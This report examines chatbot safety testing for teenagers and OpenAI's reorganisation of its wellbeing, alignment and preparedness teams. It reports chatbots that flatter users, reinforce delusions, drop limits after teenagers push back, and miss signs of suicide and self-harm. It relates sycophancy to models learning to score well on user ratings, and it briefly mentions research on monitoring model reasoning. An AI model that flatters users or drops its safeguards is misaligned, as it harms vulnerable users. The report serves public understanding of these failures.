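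The extra instructions reduced the overall failure rate on the clinicians' criteria from 43.3% to 24.9%. Failures involving emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%. But when a teenager hinted at suicide, the chatbots failed to respond properly 52% of the time with or without the instructions, and failures to respond to self-harm stayed close to 75%.

Age prediction can therefore make a chatbot act less like a friend or partner without making it better at noticing danger. This matches the Youth AI Safety Institute's results for ChatGPT for Teens. Some consumer apps have crisis banners that the developer interfaces lack, so a teenager using those apps might at least see a helpline number.

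Without the extra instructions, failure rates on diagnosis, medication and substance misuse rose by 10 to 12 percentage points when a simulated teenager pushed back after a chatbot set a limit. More than 80% of the chatbots showed this pattern. Real teenagers also push back, so a test that ends with the first refusal will make a chatbot look safer than it is.

### The companies' measures compared

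| | Anthropic | Character.AI | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum age | 18 | 18 for open-ended chat, lower for other features | 13, or younger with a supervised account | 13 for the assistant; teenagers' access to characters suspended in January 2026 |
| Age check | User's statement, then classifiers and review | In-house age model, with Persona for disputed cases | Account age, plus age estimation in the United States | Stated age, plus age prediction |
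| Crisis route | Banner with ThroughLine's helplines | Page of support resources | Helpline information | Referral to expert resources |
| Parental tools | None, since minors may not use it | Reports on activity and time spent | Family Link can switch Gemini off | Controls over characters and a view of topics, announced in October 2025 |
| Published scores on self-harm or sycophancy | Both, in December 2025 | None known | None known | None known |

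## Who did the work at OpenAI, compared with alignment research

Anthropic has one head of user well-being policy. OpenAI divided the same work among several teams and a large pool of outside clinicians, and it has not published how large those teams are. Between late 2025 and autumn 2026, OpenAI lost or dismissed many senior safety staff and reorganised its alignment research and catastrophic-risk testing. There is little direct evidence that wellbeing work grew by taking resources from alignment research, and some of the best-known losses in alignment research happened too early for this to explain them.

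### The people who worked on wellbeing

The model policy team did the central research. Andrea Vallone founded the team during her three years at OpenAI, where she also contributed to GPT-4, GPT-5 and the company's reasoning models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*. Her team led the work behind the October 2025 report on ChatGPT's answers to people in crisis. Vallone wrote on LinkedIn that she had spent the year on how a model should respond to emotional over-reliance or early signs of mental distress, a question with "almost no established precedents".

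The model behavior team, which had distrusted the flattering GPT-4o update before its release, also worked on ChatGPT's replies to distressed users. In August 2025 its leader, Joanne Jang, left to start a team exploring new ways for people and AI to interact. According to WIRED's *A Research Leader Behind ChatGPT’s Mental Health Work Is Leaving OpenAI*, OpenAI moved the remaining staff under Max Schwarzer, who led post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a chatbot. This kind of training had produced the flattery, so reporting to Schwarzer may have given the team's warnings more weight or made them less independent.

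Other safety researchers ran OpenAI's first study of users' emotional wellbeing, conducted with MIT. Hill and Valentino-DeVries traced the study's origins to the voice mode that OpenAI demonstrated in May 2024. Outside testers with early access had thanked the chatbot more often than usual and, when testing ended, told it "I'll miss you". After finding that the heaviest users fared worst, the researchers suggested nudging people to take a break during very long sessions. But they weren't sure how hard to press the product team, and some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. OpenAI dropped the idea and returned to it months later, when reports emerged of how badly some users had been affected. The company already had the staff and the finding in March 2025, so more staff might not have helped.

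Ryan Beiermeister led product policy until OpenAI dismissed her in January 2026. By August, Sara Johansen, formerly of the Expert Council, was OpenAI's head of mental health and well-being product policy. The permanent post suggests that the company no longer treated the subject as a temporary emergency, though the title doesn't indicate how many people worked under her.

OpenAI has not named or counted the engineers who built parental controls, age prediction and the teen version of ChatGPT. It says only that a small team reviews possible alerts to parents. If a classifier sent that team 11,400 cases a week, as it might with a million teenagers' accounts linked to a parent's, and each case took ten minutes, the reviews would take 1,900 hours a week, or nearly 50 full-time reviewers. The review work grows with the number of ChatGPT users, whereas the work needed for an alignment experiment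 does not.

The outside clinicians are the largest group whose size has been published. More than 170 helped with the October 2025 update, and by August 2026 OpenAI was working with more than 260 mental health experts. According to board member Zico Kolter, fewer people, roughly 200, work on safety at OpenAI. But the company has not said how many hours the experts work. If each gave 20 hours a year, all 260 would work about as many hours as three full-time employees.

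### Vallone's move to Anthropic

Vallone told colleagues in October 2025 that she was leaving, the same month OpenAI published her team's results. OpenAI confirmed her departure to WIRED, and a spokesperson said the company was looking for a replacement. In the meantime, her team would report directly to Johannes Heidecke, head of Safety Systems. Heidecke left in July 2026.

Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Having a Mental Health Crisis* presented Vallone's exit as a sign that ChatGPT's mental health team was "bleeding talent". Losing a founder is serious, but it doesn't show whether the rest of the team was shrinking or growing.

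The Financial Times later reported a possible reason for Vallone's exit. In *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development*, two people familiar with the matter said OpenAI had given her the "impossible" mission of protecting the mental health of users who were becoming attached to ChatGPT. Vallone did not respond to the newspaper's request for comment. "Impossible" could mean that she had too few people, that the company's wish for a popular chatbot conflicted with her work, or that nobody knew how to do it.

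In January 2026 she joined Anthropic (Field, 2026, *An OpenAI safety research lead departed for Anthropic*). She joined its alignment team under Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team until May 2024.

### What happened to alignment research

In early 2026, OpenAI disbanded another team with "alignment" in its name. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had reassigned the team's seven employees and given their leader, Joshua Achiam, the title of chief futurist. An OpenAI spokesperson told TechCrunch that the rest of the team was six or seven people.

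Sources describe the mission alignment team's work differently. TechCrunch called it the Alignment team and quoted a description of work on getting AI to follow human intent. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* called it Superalignment's successor. But according to Platformer, OpenAI had created the team in 2024 to promote the company's mission. Data Phoenix said it was supposed to communicate that mission to employees and the public and check that the company's internal operations were consistent with it. Most of that is not alignment research, so the end of the team is weak evidence that OpenAI was doing less of it.

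Alignment research continued elsewhere in the company. When OpenAI merged its safety and research organisations in July 2026, it put Mia Glaese, already head of alignment, in charge of safety. Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, whom OpenAI dismissed that autumn, described their work in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Korbak studied whether people can still monitor a model by reading its written reasoning, and investigated why this had become harder with OpenAI's newest models. Balesni worked on tests for misalignment. Wang, who returned to OpenAI in 2025, helped lead a programme of safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

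OpenAI defended firing three AI safety researchers, alleging a "breach of trust", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The researchers wrote that they had followed the company's norms and that colleagues were now afraid to speak openly. Neither side said the firings happened because OpenAI was moving resources to wellbeing work.

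### The July merger and the dispute over preparedness

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote in a staff memo seen by WIRED's Maxwell Zeff that the company was training models much faster and releasing them sooner, which made safety work harder than ever to coordinate. All safety teams would now report to Glaese, as vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of Safety Systems. Vallone's model policy team had been part of Safety Systems, so the people whose work concerns suicidal users and those who do alignment research now probably report to the same executive.

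Chen argued that safety staff could influence a model earlier and more directly if they worked alongside its developers. Critics cited by The Next Web replied that a safety team inside research has less independence and less power to delay a launch. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o supports Chen's argument, because testers who first object just before release are easy to overrule. But putting them in the research department doesn't by itself stop anyone from overruling them.

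The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. Dylan Scandinaro, who had led the team since February, moved to work on the risks of self-improving AI. OpenAI denied disbanding the team. A spokesperson told TNW that the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for self-improving AI, all reporting to Jain. By both accounts, senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for the work, and the dispute is over whether a group divided this way is still a team.

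Other safety staff were leaving at the same time. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) listed Heidecke, Achiam, head of ethics Chloé Bakalar, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. It also cited a WIRED report that the teams overseeing alignment of the most powerful models were in a "messy reorganization". One Axios source called the wider departures, which included commercial executives, a long-overdue clearing out of underperforming leaders.

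It is unclear how the changes affected OpenAI's willingness to stop a model. In August it slowed its next model because of what that model could do in cyberattacks, and around the start of October it cancelled the launch of another that had failed its safety tests, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*. It did not hold back GPT-5.6 Sol, despite that model's much worse score on a self-harm test. The cases aren't equivalent, because OpenAI had data from real users to weigh against the score, but the comparison suggests that OpenAI gave more weight to a warning about cyberattacks than to one about suicidal users.

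### The promise of 20% of computing power

Of the resources OpenAI promised its alignment researchers, outsiders know most about computing power. In July 2023, the company pledged 20% of its computing power to its Superalignment team over four years. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported from about half a dozen sources that the team never received anything close to that. The company set computing budgets each quarter, and its leaders routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips between budgets. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

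Five of the sources said the chip shortage worsened after Ilya Sutskever, the team's other leader, voted to fire Altman in November 2023. Another said the team had been short of chips from the start. The researchers still published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but had to give up more ambitious ideas.

The wording of the pledge was ambiguous. One source told Kahn that nobody had explained whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the last year. The 20% was also a share of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so if the company later had five times as much, the pledge would cover only 4% of the new total.

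According to Bernard and Hendrix, the eight states suing OpenAI call a pledge of this kind unfulfilled. If they mean this one, OpenAI can use the pledge's vagueness to argue that it still had three years to fulfill it when it disbanded the team. But OpenAI can hardly keep a promise to a team that no longer exists, unless it gave the computing power to the same research elsewhere. It has not published figures showing that it did.

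### Known sizes of the teams

The published figures cover different years and count different things, so they can't be added up or turned into a ratio.

| Function | Known size | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model policy | Not published | November 2025 | WIRED |
| Model behavior | Not published | August 2025 | WIRED |
| Mental health product policy | Head named, staff not published | August 2026 | OpenAI |
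| Engineers for parental controls, age prediction and teen accounts | Not published | None | None |
| Reviewers of alerts to parents | "Small team", number not published | September 2025 | OpenAI's launch announcement |
| Outside mental health experts | More than 260, hours not published | August 2026 | OpenAI |
| Superalignment | About 25 when disbanded | May 2024 | Kahn |
| All staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence | About 16, down from about 30 | August 2024 | Daniel Kokotajlo, in Fortune |
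| Mission alignment | Six or seven, or seven | February 2026 | TechCrunch and Platformer |
| Alignment research under Glaese | Not published | July 2026 | Zeff |
| Preparedness | Not published | August 2026 | TNW |
| Everyone working on safety | About 200 | 2026 | Zico Kolter |

Most of the specific numbers for alignment research come from reports about teams that OpenAI was closing or that people were leaving. Journalists have less reason to count a team that is quietly hiring, so the table probably overstates how much alignment research shrank.

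### What job advertisements, papers and court filings can show

A job advertisement shows what work a company wants to hire someone to do, but not whether anyone took the job, how many people the company hired through it, or what they ended up working on. When Altman announced on X in December 2025 that OpenAI was looking for a head of preparedness, he mentioned models' effects on mental health and their growing skill at finding security flaws. By August 2026, the three areas OpenAI listed for preparedness did not include mental health. The subject may have moved to another team, or may never have been a large part of the job.

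Author lists show who contributed to research, but rarely how much time each person spent on it. They can also credit the wrong employer. Korbak and colleagues wrote that they had started their best-known paper, on monitoring models' reasoning, before they joined OpenAI. Many people who do wellbeing work, such as an engineer who fixes a delay in parental alerts, don't publish papers, so counting papers would overstate the size of alignment research relative to wellbeing work.

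System cards are good evidence of what OpenAI tested before a release, such as emotional reliance from November 2025, but not of how much work each test took. A row of scores may represent months of work with clinicians or an automated test rerun in an afternoon. David Robinson led these safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He resigned in October 2026, writing in The Atlantic that the company was sprinting from launch to launch without the care he thought necessary. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening security, working more with outside testers and improving its monitoring of models.

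Counting OpenAI's public announcements gives equal weight to posts that may have taken very different amounts of work. For example, the company's *Safety* news page lists a report with new protections for teenagers under the same heading as a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads.

Court filings are the most promising of these sources because they can contain budgets and staffing charts, but a complaint quotes only the documents the plaintiffs' lawyers selected. A stock market filing would be more systematic, but OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list*). Even a public prospectus would normally give total headcount and research spending without separating out suicide prevention.

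### Did wellbeing work displace alignment research?

The most direct support for displacement is a Financial Times report from early 2026, citing ten current and former employees, that OpenAI was redirecting resources from long-term research to ChatGPT (summarised in TechBriefly (2026)). Some of those resources could have gone to making ChatGPT safer for its users, since that is also work on ChatGPT. Altman also told staff to cut back on what he called side quests and concentrate on the chatbot. If about 200 people have to cover more kinds of harm and more launches, some of them must be spending less time on something else.

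But Jerry Tworek, whose requests for more computing power and staff the newspaper described, did not work on alignment. He had led the development of OpenAI's first reasoning model and wanted resources for models that can keep learning from new data. The newspaper's example is therefore about ChatGPT crowding out research into more capable AI.

When Leike left OpenAI in 2024, he complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and he made much the same criticism to the Financial Times in 2026. Lawfare published an argument that the best explanation for the end of Superalignment was that OpenAI no longer took catastrophic risk seriously. Neither blamed work on users' wellbeing. Parental controls are part of a product, but they are very unlikely to be what Leike was criticizing.

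Wellbeing work also cannot have caused alignment research's largest known losses of chips and staff, because it had barely begun when they happened. OpenAI refused Superalignment's requests for chips in 2023 and early 2024 and disbanded the team in May 2024. Kokotajlo's count had fallen by nearly half by that August, when John Schulman, who led alignment work, left for Anthropic, according to the newsletter Obsolete. OpenAI did not receive its first warnings about users in distress until March 2025.

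The timing of the 2026 changes is consistent with wellbeing work displacing alignment research, but departures alone don't establish that. Stronger evidence would be that OpenAI had moved alignment researchers to wellbeing, or cut alignment posts to pay for wellbeing posts, and nobody has reported either. OpenAI reassigned the mission alignment staff to different parts of the company, and their new jobs are not publicly known. The clearest case of someone moving between the two fields is Vallone, who left wellbeing work at OpenAI to work on alignment at another company.

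Both kinds of work more plausibly competed with the release schedule than with each other. Chen's memo and Robinson's resignation essay describe safety staff struggling to keep up with product launches or influence them, and the stalled break reminder is another example. If OpenAI had done no wellbeing work, it might have released models faster rather than done more alignment work.

### Did it bring in new people and money?

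OpenAI presents its wellbeing work as an expansion. Johansen described the partnership with the American Psychological Association as building on the company's existing efforts with experts, and OpenAI lists crisis resources, parental controls and age prediction among its additions. This is credible because Johansen, the psychiatrists who grade answers about mania and the reviewers who read possible alerts would not otherwise have been studying how to supervise a superhuman model.

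The lawsuits and new laws also give OpenAI reasons to spend money that it would not have spent on alignment research. A company would not have to cut its alignment budget to pay for the audits that SB 1119 requires, because it could take the money from advertising or a new product instead.

However, OpenAI has published no budget for wellbeing, and the new activity could have come from existing staff working harder. The company already had a model policy team before 2025. If it moved engineers from other ChatGPT work to build parental controls, its safety effort grew but its total effort did not. Two people close to Vallone's departure also thought her task was impossible, which suggests that her team did not have plenty of resources.

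Still, the clinicians, reviewers and product features more likely added to OpenAI's safety work than took resources from alignment research, since they require different skills and very little of its computing power. This explanation is less convincing for the researchers in Safety Systems, who could have worked on either subject and were few enough for the choice to matter.

### Is wellbeing work itself alignment research?

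Anthropic evidently thinks the skills overlap, since it put Vallone on its alignment team. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a statement consistent with this view when they replied to Leike in May 2024. They emphasized testing models under development more than theories about controlling future ones, and wrote that "empirical understanding can help inform the way forward" (Kahn). On that approach, researchers can learn how training goes wrong from failures in the chatbot people use today.

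Sycophancy is a good example of such a failure, because training on users' ratings pushed ChatGPT towards pleasing people more than helping them. Alignment researchers have long worried about models that learn to score well on a measure instead of meeting the goal behind it. OpenAI's Superalignment team worked on the closely related problem of how to train a system whose answers people cannot judge. A user with a growing delusion is already a poor judge of ChatGPT's answers, and may give a thumbs-up to one that makes the delusion worse even if ChatGPT is no smarter than the user.

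The organisations that test models also treat user wellbeing and alignment as related. Transluce measured how often chatbots reinforce delusions, and it is one of the groups assessing alignment from inside OpenAI.

One objection is that the April 2025 update was as much a business decision as a failure of training, since OpenAI overruled its own testers. Better alignment research might have explained the flattery, but it wouldn't have let the testers block the launch. The objection applies to the decision to launch, but not to the later work of finding out which reward signals had produced the flattery and how to test for it.

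A stronger objection is that the October 2025 retraining worked because clinicians could recognise a bad answer, while alignment research on more capable systems has to prepare for cases where no expert can. A team could train ChatGPT to respond very well to suicidal users and still not know how to supervise an automated researcher whose work nobody understands.

Work on sycophancy, delusions and safeguards that weaken in long conversations can reasonably count as alignment research on current models. Quiet hours, identity checks, crisis hotlines and alerts to parents are not alignment research, because they would be just as necessary if the model did exactly what OpenAI intended. OpenAI has not published how it divides its effort between these two kinds of work.
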